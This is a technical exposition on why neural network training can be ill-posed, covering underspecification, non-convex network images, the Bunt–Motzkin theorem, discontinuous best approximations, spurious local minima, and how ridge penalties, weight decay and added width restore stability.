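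For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues repeated training with small changes, such as a different random seed, and compared the resulting models on stress tests, which are evaluations on particular subgroups, on shifted data or on inputs altered in a specific way. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. On the standard ImageNet validation images, the models were 75.9% accurate, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model from the same pre-trained weights, and these were 86.2% accurate, with a spread of 0.09 points. Despite these nearly identical scores, the models' performance on shifted images varied substantially. They found similar effects in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

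Underspecification differs from a failure that all models trained on the same data share. For instance, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and a classifier trained on such photographs can learn to rely on the marks. Because the marks improve accuracy on similar photographs, training favors using them, and all well-trained models will do worse without them. With underspecification, some models fail while others with the same score do not. The repeated runs produce only a small part of the possible models, so agreement among them does not prove that the data determine the answer.

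### Different training predictions with the same loss

The squared loss is strictly convex in the predictions, meaning that its value at the midpoint of two different prediction vectors p and q is less than the average of its values at p and q. More precisely,

|(p + q)/2 − y|² = ½|p − y|² + ½|q − y|² − ¼|p − q|².

The midpoint argument for least squares therefore applies to any convex image, so the best predictions are unique if a minimiser exists. The absolute error is convex but not strictly convex, so ties can occur even for linear models. For example, with labels 0 and 1, every constant prediction between 0 and 1 has a total absolute error of 1.

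The loss is usually strictly convex in a network's predictions, but the set of predictions the network can produce (its image) is usually not convex, so different predictions can tie for the lowest loss. This happens for a ReLU network with one hidden neuron and biases, trained with squared error on the inputs −1, 0 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 0. The functions ½ − ½ ReLU(−x) and ½ − ¼ ReLU(x) predict (0, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 0). Both have a total loss of ½, the lowest possible, because the network's predictions cannot rise and then fall as x increases. The midpoint of the two predictions, (¼, ½, ¼), has a lower loss of 0.375, but the network cannot produce it because it rises and then falls.

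### The Bunt–Motzkin theorem

Ties like this occur for every closed set that is not convex. By the Bunt–Motzkin theorem, a closed set in Euclidean space is convex if every point of the space has exactly one nearest point in the set. *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (2010) credits Bunt and Motzkin with independent proofs in the mid-1930s. *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions* (2026) also credits Kritikos, who published a proof in 1938.

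We can prove the theorem by showing that, for each point x outside the set C, some half-space contains C but not x. Let P(y) be the unique point of C nearest to y.

1. The map P is continuous. If y_n converges to y, the points P(y_n) stay bounded, and the limit of any convergent subsequence is a nearest point to y, so it must be P(y).
2. Take any r > 0. For each y in the closed ball of radius r around x, start at x and move a distance r directly away from P(y). This gives a continuous map from the ball to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some y maps to itself.
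3. For this y, the point x lies on the segment from y to P(y). By the triangle inequality, P(y) is then also the nearest point to x, so P(y) = P(x).
4. The open ball around y that reaches exactly to P(x) therefore contains no point of C. As r grows, these balls fill an open half-space that contains x and has P(x) on its boundary. The set C must lie in the complementary half-space.

Hence C is an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it convex.

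In 1961 Victor Klee asked whether the same is true in every Hilbert space. *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) proves that it is true when the set is weakly closed or the nearest point varies continuously. Klee's general question was still open in 2007, when *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*, by Bauschke, Wang and colleagues, extended the finite-dimensional theorem to other ways of measuring distance.

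### Why small networks have ties

Christof and Kowalczyk proved that the closure of a network's image is either non-convex or the whole space. Their result covers networks of any depth with one output and continuous, non-polynomial activations. For one hidden layer and a finite training set with distinct inputs, the proof is short. Suppose the closure is convex but not the whole space. Then there are a nonzero vector v and a number c such that v·p ≤ c for every prediction vector p in the image. Multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by any number, positive or negative, multiplies p by that number, so v·p must be 0, since otherwise some multiple of it would exceed c. So v is perpendicular to the predictions of each individual neuron, and therefore to every sum of such predictions. But sums of enough neurons can approximate any label vector, including v itself, so v·v = 0, which contradicts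 v being nonzero.

Together with the Bunt–Motzkin theorem, this shows that if some label vector is not realisable, then at least one label vector has two or more best predictions in the closure of the image. Multiplying that label vector by any positive number gives another with the same property, so there are uncountably many such label vectors.

Christof also showed that, among all label vectors of length 1, those that the network fits worst have more than one best prediction. If such a vector had only one, we could increase the loss by moving the vector slightly away from that prediction along the unit sphere. For the network a ReLU(wx) on the inputs −1 and 1, whose possible predictions form the two coordinate axes, the worst label vectors lie halfway between the axes, such as (0.71, 0.71).

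Training rarely reaches the exact minimum, so it matters whether the non-convexity remains when we ignore small errors. Petersen and colleagues proved that it does for ReLU, the logistic function and many other activations: the set of functions within a uniform distance r of the image is not convex for any r. This is because scaling the last layer magnifies every gap. If the midpoint of two functions in the image is 0.01 away from the image, multiplying both functions by 1,000 puts their midpoint 10 away.

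A network that can fit every label vector has no such ties, because its best predictions are the labels themselves. Christof and Kowalczyk suggest that this may be one reason very large networks are easier to train. But the extra neurons usually leave predictions away from the training inputs less constrained, and therefore less certain.

Some activations let a network with one input and a single hidden neuron approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval. Christof and Kowalczyk showed that we can turn any continuous activation into one of these by making an arbitrarily small change on an arbitrarily short interval. The changed part contains small copies of all polynomials with rational coefficients, and the network's weights select and enlarge the right one.

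### When non-uniqueness is harmless

Exact ties between training predictions are rare if the labels vary continuously. Let d(y) be the distance from the label vector y to the image. Then

|y|² − d(y)² = sup (2y·p − |p|²),

where the supremum is over all p in the image. The right-hand side is a convex function of y, because it is a supremum of affine functions. If p and q are both best predictions, this function has a kink at y, since two affine functions with different slopes, 2p and 2q, touch it there. A convex function on a finite-dimensional space can have kinks only on a set of volume zero. Labels drawn from a continuous distribution therefore have unique best predictions in the closure of the image with probability 1. This argument does not apply to labels restricted to 0 and 1, and (0, 1, 0) did produce a tie above. Even when ties have probability zero, labels close to a tie can still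 make the best predictions jump after a small correction.

Different functions are harmless if they agree wherever we will use them, or if we only care about their average error on data like the training set. Equal accuracy does not guarantee agreement on individual cases. Two classifiers that are each 75.9% accurate can disagree on up to 48.2% of images, which happens when they never make a mistake on the same image. We can measure how much models disagree in practice by training several with different random seeds and comparing their predictions on the inputs we will use them for.

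## Checking whether the best network is stable when labels change

A small correction to one label can completely change which network is best, as in the earlier example of the one-unit ReLU network c·max(ax, 0) on the inputs 1 and −1. Its image consists of the two coordinate axes, so the best predictions keep the label that is larger in absolute value and replace the other with 0. When the two labels are nearly equal in absolute value, a small correction can change which one is kept.

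| Labels | Best predictions | Smallest squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | (1, 0) | 0.9801 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1.01) | (0, 1.01) | 1 |

Raising the second label from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the best predictions by about 1.42, while the smallest loss rises by only about 0.02. The change can be larger on other inputs. For example, the prediction at x = 10 falls from 10 to 0 because the best function changes from max(x, 0) to 1.01·max(−x, 0).

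The smallest loss cannot jump in this way for any network, because it is the square of d(y), the distance from the label vector y to the image, and d(y) changes by at most as much as the labels do. The old predictions also remain nearly optimal after a small change in the labels, so someone who only needs a low loss can keep the old network. If p is a best prediction vector for y and the labels change to y′, the distance from p to the new labels is at most d(y) + |y′ − y|, which is at most d(y′) + 2|y′ − y|. In the example, (1, 0) has a loss of 1.0201 for the new labels, about 2% above the minimum.

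The training loss also limits how far the predictions can jump. By the triangle inequality, two prediction vectors p and p′ for labels y and y′ satisfy

|p′ − p| ≤ |p − y| + |y − y′| + |y′ − p′|,

whether or not they are optimal. If two networks both have a mean squared error of 0.0001 and the labels barely change, the root-mean-square difference between their training predictions is at most about 0.02. Large jumps on the training inputs therefore require a large training loss.

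### Why no choice among ties is continuous

At the labels (1, 1) we can choose either (1, 0) or (0, 1), but both choices leave a jump, because the best predictions are near (1, 0) on one side of the tie and near (0, 1) on the other. Every tie in Lᵖ with 1 < p < ∞ forces a jump in the same way. If a target f has two best approximations, g and h, then moving the target from f towards g makes g the only best approximation. This is because the ball around the new target with g on its boundary lies inside the ball around f with g on its boundary, and touches the larger ball's boundary only at g. The interior of the larger ball contains no function in the image, so every other function in the image is farther from the new target than g is. Moving the target towards h makes h the only best approximation, so any rule for choosing a best approximation must jump at f.

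In *Approximation by neural networks is not continuous*, Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt (1999) used this argument to show that a best approximation can be chosen continuously only if every target has exactly one. They combined this result with a theorem of L. P. Vlasov, which implies that if the best approximations in Lᵖ are unique and vary continuously, the set they come from is convex. The functions that n hidden neurons can compute do not form a convex set if the neurons are linearly independent, since the average of two such functions may need more than n neurons. Networks with one hidden layer of Heaviside, tanh or Gaussian units therefore have no continuous best-approximation map in Lᵖ. Restricting the targets to small functions does not help, because scaling a target and its best approximations by the same positive number preserves ties and jumps.

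The condition p > 1 matters because, when p = 1, we can sometimes choose best predictions that vary continuously with the labels. Suppose the model is a straight line wx + b on the inputs 1 and −1, with at most one of w and b nonzero. Its predictions are (b, b) or (w, −w). Under the squared loss, changing the labels from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) moves the best predictions from (0.505, 0.505) to (0.505, −0.505). Under the absolute error, which is the case p = 1, both label vectors have many best predictions. We can choose (0.01, 0.01) for the first and (0.01, −0.01) for the second, each with a total absolute error of 0.99. *Continuity of Approximation by Neural Networks in Lp Spaces* (Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, 2001) gives a continuous rule for choosing the best among this model's predictions.

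### From universal approximation to ill-posedness at every depth

Christof and Kowalczyk extended the result to networks of any depth with one output and continuous, non-polynomial activations. They start from the universal approximation theorem, which states that sums of enough neurons approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as we like. The theorem concerns networks of growing width, but it also restricts the image of a fixed network.

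Suppose the image lay in a half-space, so some nonzero linear functional μ satisfied μ(f) ≤ c for every f in the image. As in the previous section, scaling the last layer forces μ(f) = 0 for every such f, which is impossible for one hidden layer and a finite training set. For a deeper network, it is enough to consider one neuron in each layer. Let g be the input to the last hidden neuron before its weight and bias are applied. Then μ(σ(βg + γ)) = 0 for all numbers β and γ. Sums of these functions approximate g, so μ(g) = 0. This removes one layer, and repeating the step leaves a single hidden layer. Sums of its neurons approximate every continuous function, so μ is zero everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that it is nonzero.

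Therefore, no half-space contains the image, so its closure is either non-convex or the whole space. If the closure is non-convex, the results of Vlasov and of Kainen and colleagues rule out a continuous best-approximation map.

The proof shows that either some target has no best approximation in the closure or every rule for choosing one is discontinuous at some target, but it does not establish which. On a finite training set, the closure always contains a nearest point, so the second case holds and the choice is unstable.

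### What a continuous rule would cost

A continuous rule becomes possible if we accept a larger error. For the two axes, Kainen and colleagues described one whose error is √2 times the smallest possible. When both labels are positive, it subtracts the smaller label from both. It predicts (0.01, 0) for the labels (1, 0.99) and (0, 0.01) for the labels (1, 1.01). The predictions no longer jump, but the squared loss is twice the minimum, and near a tie the rule is hardly better than predicting 0 for both examples.

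No continuous rule for the two axes achieves a factor smaller than √2. If a rule's error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error, the rule must leave points on the axes unchanged, because the smallest error there is zero. As the labels move from (s, 0) to (s, s) and then to (0, s), the predictions therefore move from the first axis to the second and must pass through (0, 0). If this happens at labels (s, t) with t ≤ s, the error is √(s² + t²), which is at least √2 times the smallest error, t. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the second half of the path.

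The error at the crossing also exceeds the smallest error by at least (√2 − 1)s, or about 0.41s. This excess grows without bound as s grows, so no continuous rule can stay within a fixed constant of the smallest error for all labels. Kainen and colleagues proved the same in Lᵖ, for 1 < p < ∞, when the hidden neurons come from a finite list of linearly independent functions and the list has more functions than the network may have neurons. They considered this a realistic model of networks on digital computers.

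Discontinuity can also reduce approximation error. Older lower bounds on this error assume that the parameters depend continuously on the target, so they do not apply to networks whose weights are chosen without that restriction. *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) studied deep ReLU networks of fixed width that approximate functions of one variable with bounded slope. It showed that letting the weights depend discontinuously on the target reduces the worst-case uniform error by at least a factor that grows like the logarithm of the network's size.

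### Christof's theorem for finite training sets

For finite training sets, Christof showed how the size of the jumps depends on how well the network fits its worst labels. The theorem uses the squared loss and has three conditions:

- The image is a cone, meaning that multiplying its members by positive numbers keeps them in the image. Networks meet this condition because we can scale the last layer.
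- For every nonzero label vector, some network has a lower loss than predicting 0 for every example.
- Some label vectors are not realisable. This is the case, for example, when a ReLU network has fewer weights than there are labels.

The second condition holds for networks but fails for linear models with fewer weights than labels. Such a linear model always has a nonzero label vector that is perpendicular to its image, and its best prediction for that vector is 0. For a network, let y be a nonzero label vector and p a prediction vector with p·y ≠ 0. Multiplying p by a small number with the same sign as p·y gives a lower loss than predicting 0. The condition could therefore fail only if y were perpendicular to the whole image, which the half-space argument rules out.

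Let Θ be the largest value of d(y)² among label vectors of length 1. Since the image is a cone, the smallest loss for any label vector y is at most Θ|y|². The second and third conditions ensure that Θ lies strictly between 0 and 1. For the two axes, d(y)² is the smaller of y₁² and y₂². When y₁² + y₂² = 1, its largest value is ½, reached at about (±0.71, ±0.71), so Θ = ½.

Under these conditions, for every C > 0 there are label vectors y with the following property. Two sequences of label vectors converge to y, every member of both sequences has a unique best prediction vector, and the best predictions for one sequence are always at least C away from those for the other.

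The proof studies a worst unit label vector ȳ, which exists because the unit sphere is compact and d is continuous:

1. Let p be a best prediction vector for ȳ. Its multiples sp with s > 0 are also available, and none of them is nearer to ȳ, so p is perpendicular to ȳ − p. Pythagoras' theorem then gives |p|² = 1 − Θ.
2. It follows that p lies at distance r = √(Θ(1 − Θ)) from the point m = (1 − Θ)ȳ, and that p − m is perpendicular to ȳ. All the best predictions for ȳ therefore lie on one sphere around m.
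3. The point m belongs to the convex hull of these best predictions. Otherwise some direction z perpendicular to ȳ would satisfy z·(p − m) > 0 for all of them. Moving ȳ slightly in the direction −z, and rescaling it to length 1, would then increase its distance to every nearby prediction vector in the image. The new label vector would have a larger loss than ȳ, which is impossible.
4. Since m is at a positive distance r from each best prediction, there must be at least two. An inequality of Jung shows that two of them, p and q, are at least r√(2N/(N − 1)) apart, where N is the number of labels.
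5. Moving the labels slightly from ȳ towards p makes p the only best prediction vector, and moving them towards q makes q the only one. Multiplying everything by a positive number makes the jump as large as we like.

For label vectors of length 1, the jump at ȳ is therefore at least

√(2NΘ(1 − Θ)/(N − 1)),

and at most 2√(Θ(1 − Θ)), the diameter of the sphere. For the two axes, N = 2 and Θ = ½, so both bounds equal 1. This is exactly the distance between the best predictions (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71). For 1,000 labels the bounds are as follows.

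| Θ | Jump at least | Jump at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The bounds in the table shrink as Θ approaches 0 or 1. When Θ is close to 0, the network fits all labels well, so competing best predictions are both close to the labels. When Θ is close to 1, the network does hardly better than predicting 0 on its worst labels, so the best predictions for those labels are all short.

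The lower bound is exact for any number N of labels. Suppose a model computes a spike with adjustable position and height, narrow enough to cover at most one training input. The model can fit any one label but predicts 0 for the other examples, so its image consists of the N coordinate axes. The unit label vector it fits worst has N equal entries, which gives Θ = 1 − 1/N and N best predictions, each √(2/N) from the others, matching the lower bound. The same model has larger jumps at other label vectors. At (1, 1, 0, …, 0), for example, the jump is as long as the label vector itself. Christof's bound therefore guarantees a jump of a certain size but does not give the size of the largest jump.

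Christof also showed how far labels can move before their best prediction stops being best. Let p be a best prediction vector for labels that the network cannot fit, and move the labels further away from p in the same direction until they are at distance s. Their squared length is now |p|² + s², so the smallest loss is at most Θ(|p|² + s²). If p is still best, the loss is s², which gives

s ≤ |p|√(Θ/(1 − Θ)).

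For the two axes, this means s ≤ |p|, so (1, 0) stops being best for the labels (1, s) once s exceeds 1. In a linear model, p would remain best however large s is.

Neither of the theorem's first two conditions can be dropped. A line through the origin is a cone with unique and stable nearest points, but it contains no better fit than 0 for labels perpendicular to the line. A closed ball around the origin also has stable nearest points and contains a better fit than 0 for every nonzero label vector, but it is not a cone.

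The quantitative bound depends on the set of inputs being finite. Christof and Kowalczyk point out that we cannot expect a gap between Θ and 1 for a network on infinitely many inputs. For example, a function with a fixed number of jumps can follow only a few oscillations of sin(kx), so its advantage over predicting 0 disappears as k grows.

### When every label vector is realisable

If the network can fit every label vector, then Θ = 0 and the best predictions on the training inputs equal the labels. These predictions change exactly as much as the labels do, so they no longer jump. But Christof proved that the set of optimal weights can still change discontinuously.

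A ReLU network with one input and two hidden neurons can fit any labels at the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and both hidden neurons compute ReLU(x + 1), with outgoing weights 1 and 0 and output bias −1. The network then outputs x at each training input, so it fits the labels perfectly. Both neurons are active at all three inputs and stay active if each incoming weight and bias changes by less than 1, so the three predictions stay on a straight line. If the middle label changes to 1 + s, with s nonzero, no straight line fits the labels. Restoring a perfect fit then requires changing some incoming weight or bias by at least 1, however small s is.

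Other optimal weights for the same labels do not have this problem. The network

y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) ReLU(x) + (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) ReLU(x − 1)

fits any labels y₁, y₂ and y₃, and all its weights vary continuously with them. Christof's result for realisable labels therefore means that some optimal weights have no counterpart nearby after the labels change. It does not rule out a continuous choice of weights. Predictions at other inputs can also remain unstable, because the training labels do not determine them. In addition, a narrow gap between two training inputs can magnify a label change into a much larger change in slope.

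### Spurious local minima

The geometry behind these jumps also produces spurious local minima, local minima with a loss above the infimum. In the two-axis example, the weights a = c = 1 are optimal for the labels (1, 0.99). For the labels (1, 1.01) they are still a local minimum, because small changes in the weights keep the predictions on the first axis, but the best predictions are now on the other axis. Christof proved that if some label vector has at least two but only finitely many best predictions, then an open set of label vectors produces suboptimal basins, whose lowest points may lie at infinity. Christof and Kowalczyk found another source of spurious local minima in networks whose activation has a straight segment, as ReLU does, and whose hidden layers have at least two neurons. If no affine function fits the target, the best affine fit corresponds to a continuum of spurious local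 minima under the usual losses. Near these weights the network computes only affine functions, but universal approximation implies that better networks exist elsewhere. As networks become more expressive and Θ falls to 0, the guaranteed jumps shrink, but the set of labels for which Christof proved that spurious local minima exist grows to include almost all label vectors.

### How often a label change causes a jump

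These theorems prove that bad labels exist but don't show how common they are. Exact ties have probability zero when the labels follow a continuous distribution, so the practical question is how often a realistic correction moves the labels across a tie.

For the two axes, suppose both labels are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correction adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each. Which label is larger in absolute value depends on whether y₁ − y₂ and y₁ + y₂ have the same sign, so the best predictions switch axes when exactly one of these signs changes. Each sign changes with probability arctan(0.01)/π, or about 0.32%, so the predictions switch in about 0.6% of cases. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, they switch in about 6%. The jumps are large enough that, even at 0.01, they contribute about 60 times as much to the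 average squared change in the predictions as all the other cases combined.

A general bound follows from comparing the losses before and after a change. If p is best for y and p′ is best for y′, then |y − p|² ≤ |y − p′|² and |y′ − p′|² ≤ |y′ − p|². Adding these inequalities and simplifying gives

(y′ − y)·(p′ − p) ≥ 0.

Raising one label therefore never lowers the best prediction for that example. Suppose the prediction rises by T in total as the label goes from −R to R. If the starting label is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, an increase of η that stays within the range raises the prediction by C or more with probability at most about ηT/(2RC). In the two-axis example, if the first label is fixed at 1 and the second varies from −2 to 2, then T = 4. When the second label increases by 0.02, the probability that its prediction jumps by at least 1 is at most about 2%, and the actual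 probability is about 1%. The bound is proportional to η, but it covers only the prediction for the example whose label changed. Other predictions may jump further, and T may grow with the number of examples.

Christof and Kowalczyk also expected the targets where best approximations jump to form a comparatively small set. They knew of no explicit dataset that provably shows such a jump for the networks in their theorem, but we can construct one for a very small network. In the previous section, a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and biases produced a tie for the inputs −1, 0 and 2 with labels (0, 1, 0). For the labels (0, 1, 0.02), the best predictions are (0, 0.51, 0.51). For (0.02, 1, 0), they are (0.51, 0.51, 0). These two sets of labels differ by about 0.028, while their best predictions differ by about 0.72.

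For larger networks, the evidence is harder to interpret. Christof offered the theorem as an explanation for the instability people commonly observe in training. But training runs can also differ because their starting weights are random, training stopped early or many functions fit the data equally well. To isolate the effect of changing a label, an experiment would have to hold the other sources of variation fixed and check that both runs come close to the lowest loss.

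Existing runs can still reveal a nearby tie. Suppose two runs on the same labels end with prediction vectors p and q and total squared losses A and B, where A is smaller. Changing the labels by a vector h changes the difference B − A by −2h·(q − p), so the smallest label change that makes the two losses equal has length

(B − A)/(2|q − p|).

For the labels (1, 0.99) and the predictions (1, 0) and (0, 0.99), the smallest label change that makes the losses equal has length about 0.007. Now suppose two runs on 1,000 labels have losses of 50.0 and 50.1 and their prediction vectors are 5 apart. A label change of length 0.01, or about 0.0003 per label if spread evenly, can then make the losses equal. If the labels are less accurate than that, they do not determine which of the two networks is better. A large required change is less conclusive, because the runs may have missed another network with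 a similar loss.

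## Repairing an ill-posed training problem

We can repair an ill-posed training problem by penalising large weights, forbidding them, enlarging the model or accepting a nearly optimal solution. The penalty restores all three of Hadamard's conditions (existence, uniqueness and stability) for linear and kernel models, but guarantees only existence for neural networks.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises F(w) = ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where λ is a positive number. For any two weight vectors w and v,

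F((w + v)/2) = ½F(w) + ½F(v) − ¼‖X(w − v)‖² − (λ/4)‖w − v‖².

The last term makes F strongly convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint of two points is below the average of its values at those points by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between them. If F(w) and F(v) are both within ε of the infimum, then ‖w − v‖² ≤ 4ε/λ, because otherwise the value at the midpoint would be below the infimum. The members of a minimising sequence therefore get arbitrarily close to each other and converge, and the limit is the only minimiser. The argument also works in infinite dimensions, so it covers kernel ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm of the function.

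In the coordinates given by the singular values s_i of X, the solution is

c_i = s_i(u_i·y)/(s_i² + λ).

The penalty limits the factor multiplying u_i·y to at most 1/(2√λ), its value at s_i = √λ, whereas without the penalty the factor would be 1/s_i, which can be arbitrarily large. The solution is therefore Lipschitz in the labels, changing by at most 1/(2√λ) times as much as they do, whatever X is.

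For the data matrix diag(1, 0.001) and λ = 0.01, the second weight is 0.001y₂/(0.000001 + 0.01), or about 0.1y₂. Changing the second label by 0.01 moves this weight by about 0.001 instead of 10. The solution is also continuous in X. If both labels are 1 and the small entry goes from 0.001 through 0 to −0.001, the second weight goes from about 0.1 through 0 to about −0.1. In the minimum-norm solution, the second weight at those three entries was 1000, 0 and −1000. In the earlier kernel example with 1,000 inputs, alternately raising and lowering the labels by 0.01 changed the fitted function by 6.4 in the norm of the space. With λ = 0.01, the change is about 1.3.

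The drawback of ridge regression is that it biases the weights. The labels (1, 0.001) have the exact solution (1, 1), but ridge regression returns about (0.99, 0.0001). It shrinks the second weight almost to zero because the data constrain that weight only weakly.

### How large the penalty should be

Suppose the true coefficient in some direction is c, and the label error in that direction has mean 0 and standard deviation η. For singular value s, the mean squared error of the ridge estimate is

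(λ²c² + s²η²)/(s² + λ)².

Its derivative in λ has the same sign as λc² − η², so the best penalty is λ = η²/c², whatever s is. For c = 1, the best penalty is 0.01 when the noise level is 0.1, and dividing the noise level by ten divides the best penalty by a hundred. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the second weight in the example when that weight's true value is 1.

| Noise η | Best λ | Error with best λ | Error with λ = 0.01 | Error without penalty |
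|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

If λ stays at 0.01, the error stays near 1 however accurate the labels become.

With infinitely many unknowns, λ must not shrink too fast either. A label error of length η moves the solution by at most η/(2√λ). If the exact data have a solution, the bias tends to 0 as λ does. The total error therefore tends to 0 if λ and η²/λ both tend to 0 as the noise falls. Setting λ = η meets this condition, but λ = η² does not.

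In practice we rarely know c or η, so people usually try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. This can bring back a small instability, because when two values of λ are nearly tied, correcting one label can switch the choice and make the solution jump.

### Weight decay and bounded weights

Weight decay applies the ridge penalty to a network, minimising L(θ) + ν|θ|², where L is the training loss and ν is positive. If L is continuous and never negative, the sum is continuous and coercive, so a minimiser exists by the basic existence theorem. In classification, the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ) has no minimiser, but adding νw² gives it one, at w ≈ 2.8 for ν = 0.01, 6.6 for ν = 0.0001 and 10.7 for ν = 0.000001.

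As ν shrinks, the penalised solutions θ_ν form a minimising sequence for L. If L has no minimiser, their norms therefore tend to infinity, as in the logistic example. If L has minimisers, let θ† be one with the smallest norm. The penalised objective is no higher at θ_ν than at θ†, and θ† minimises L, so |θ_ν| is at most |θ†|. The θ_ν therefore stay bounded, and any limit they approach is a minimiser of L with the smallest norm. This argument is classical for Tikhonov regularisation. Martinet and Bungert use it to select weights for shallow ReLU networks when their existence theorem guarantees a best function but not a particular set of weights.

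When L has no minimiser, adding the penalty makes a solution exist but raises the training loss, which Le and colleagues warn may be high. With their triangular factors, this loss can fall slowly as ν shrinks. The factors can produce the matrix with rows (ε, 1) and (1, 0), but not its limit as ε goes to 0, which swaps two numbers. For each matrix they can produce in this family, the squared error is ε² and the squared weights add up to at least 4/ε + 2ε. Among these matrices, the penalised objective is lowest near ε = (2ν)^(1/3), which is 0.13 for ν = 0.001. To make ε ten times smaller, we must make ν a thousand times smaller.

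Requiring every weight to lie between −B and B also restores the existence of a best model, because the allowed weights form a compact set. This constraint leaves the loss unchanged, but the best weights may lie on the boundary and depend on B.

Neither repair makes the best network unique or stable. For example, the network c·max(ax, 0) can give a nonzero prediction for only one of the inputs 1 and −1. If we add the penalty ν(a² + c²), the penalty for a positive prediction p = c|a| is at least 2νp, with equality when c = |a|. Minimising (p − y)² + 2νp then gives p = y − ν if the label y exceeds ν. With ν = 0.1, changing the labels from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) makes the best predictions jump from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.91). At the labels (1, 1), the jump has length √2(1 − ν). It vanishes only when ν reaches 1, where the network predicts zero for both examples, and even then the predictions jump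 at the labels (2, 2).

Bounding the weights by B limits the predictions to B². The jump at (s, s) then has length √2 · min(s, B²), so there is still a jump for every positive s.

Changing ν can also make the best predictions jump. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an example with the inputs −100 and 1 and the labels 1 and 10. With the loss and penalty above, a single neuron fits the second example when ν is small, predicting 10 − ν. As ν increases past about 9.09, the best predictions for the two examples switch from (0, 0.91) to (0.91, 0). Fitting the first example incurs a smaller penalty because its large input needs only a small weight.

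Weight decay restores the weaker, set-valued form of stability. The penalised loss is no higher at a minimiser θ than at zero weights, so |θ| ≤ |y|/√ν for the squared loss and a network that predicts 0 at zero weights. Minimisers for nearby labels are therefore bounded, and by continuity, as the labels converge to y, any limit of their minimisers is a minimiser for y. This makes the problem strongly well-posed in the sense of Bounja and colleagues, even where a small change in the labels makes the best weights jump.

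### Christof's theorems on penalties

Christof proved that such failures also occur with activations other than ReLU and with more than one neuron. For networks, his result covers any depth, twice-differentiable activations and penalties ν(|θ₁|ᵖ + |θ₂|ᵖ + …) with p between 1 and 2. The number of training examples must exceed (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, the number of coefficients in a quadratic polynomial of d variables, where d is the number of inputs. The minimum is 4 examples for one input, 67 for ten inputs and 308,506 for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

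The quadratic polynomials come from expanding the network around zero weights. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight, so terms of at most second order in the weights contain products of at most two inputs. With enough examples, some label vector v of length 1 is perpendicular to the values of every quadratic polynomial on the training inputs. Suppose the network predicts 0 when its weights are zero, and let the labels be sv. Then small weights cannot lower the loss at second order, but they raise the penalty, so zero weights are a local minimum for every s.

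What happens globally depends on s:

- When s is small, zero weights are the only global minimiser. Without a penalty, the network could fit every nonzero label vector better than by predicting 0, and the penalty destroys this advantage for some label vectors, however small ν is.
- When s is large and ν is small enough, some other network has a lower objective, so zero weights are a spurious local minimum. The gap can be as large as we like, and such minima occur for an open set of labels and penalties.
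- Somewhere in between, zero weights stop being optimal. Just beyond this value of s, all minimisers lie outside a fixed neighbourhood of zero, so the best weights have to jump.

The jump occurs in the network c·tanh(ax) on the inputs 1 and 3, with penalty 0.1(a² + c²). For small weights, the predictions are close to ca(1, 3), which is perpendicular to both label vectors below. For the labels (0.9, −0.3), the best weights are zero. For (0.93, −0.31), they are about a = 0.81 and c = 0.21, or both with the opposite sign, and the predictions are about (0.14, 0.21). A label change of length about 0.03 therefore moves the predictions by about 0.25.

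The theorem shows that there are uncountably many bad combinations of labels and penalties, but it doesn't show how often real data come near one. Christof also notes that the size of a network's weights usually has no direct connection with the size of its output. It is therefore often unclear which features of the function a penalty discourages.

### More neurons

If a network has enough neurons to fit every label vector, its best training predictions no longer jump as the labels change, even without a penalty. But Christof's theorem also applies to such networks, so adding a penalty to a large smooth network can still make its weights jump.

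For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however, combining weight decay with enough neurons makes the training predictions well-posed. With two neurons in the example above, each label gets its own neuron. The penalised problem is then to minimise

|p − y|² + 2ν(|p₁| + |p₂|),

which is strictly convex in the predictions p. Each prediction is its label moved towards zero by ν, or zero if the label is smaller than ν in absolute value. For ν = 0.1, the predictions change from (0.9, 0.89) to (0.9, 0.91) when the labels change from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01).

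The same holds in general if the network has one output, no output bias and at least as many hidden neurons as training examples, and the penalty covers all weights and hidden biases:

1. Among all rescalings of a neuron that keep its function, the cheapest costs 2ν|c|, where c is the outgoing weight when the incoming weights and bias have total length 1.
2. Let R(p) be the smallest possible sum of |c| over all networks of any width with predictions p. This function is convex, because we can average two networks by placing them side by side and halving their outgoing weights.
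3. With n examples, n neurons are enough. If there are more, their prediction vectors are linearly dependent. We can then shift the outgoing weights, without changing the predictions or increasing the sum of |c|, until one of them reaches zero.
4. Training therefore minimises |p − y|² + 2νR(p), which has a unique minimiser p. For two label vectors y and y′, the convexity of R gives |p′ − p|² ≤ (y′ − y)·(p′ − p), so the predictions change by no more than the labels.

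Step 1 relies on ReLU's scaling property, which twice-differentiable activations generally lack, so the argument does not contradict Christof's theorem. Step 3 needs the extra width, and the jump returns with a single neuron.

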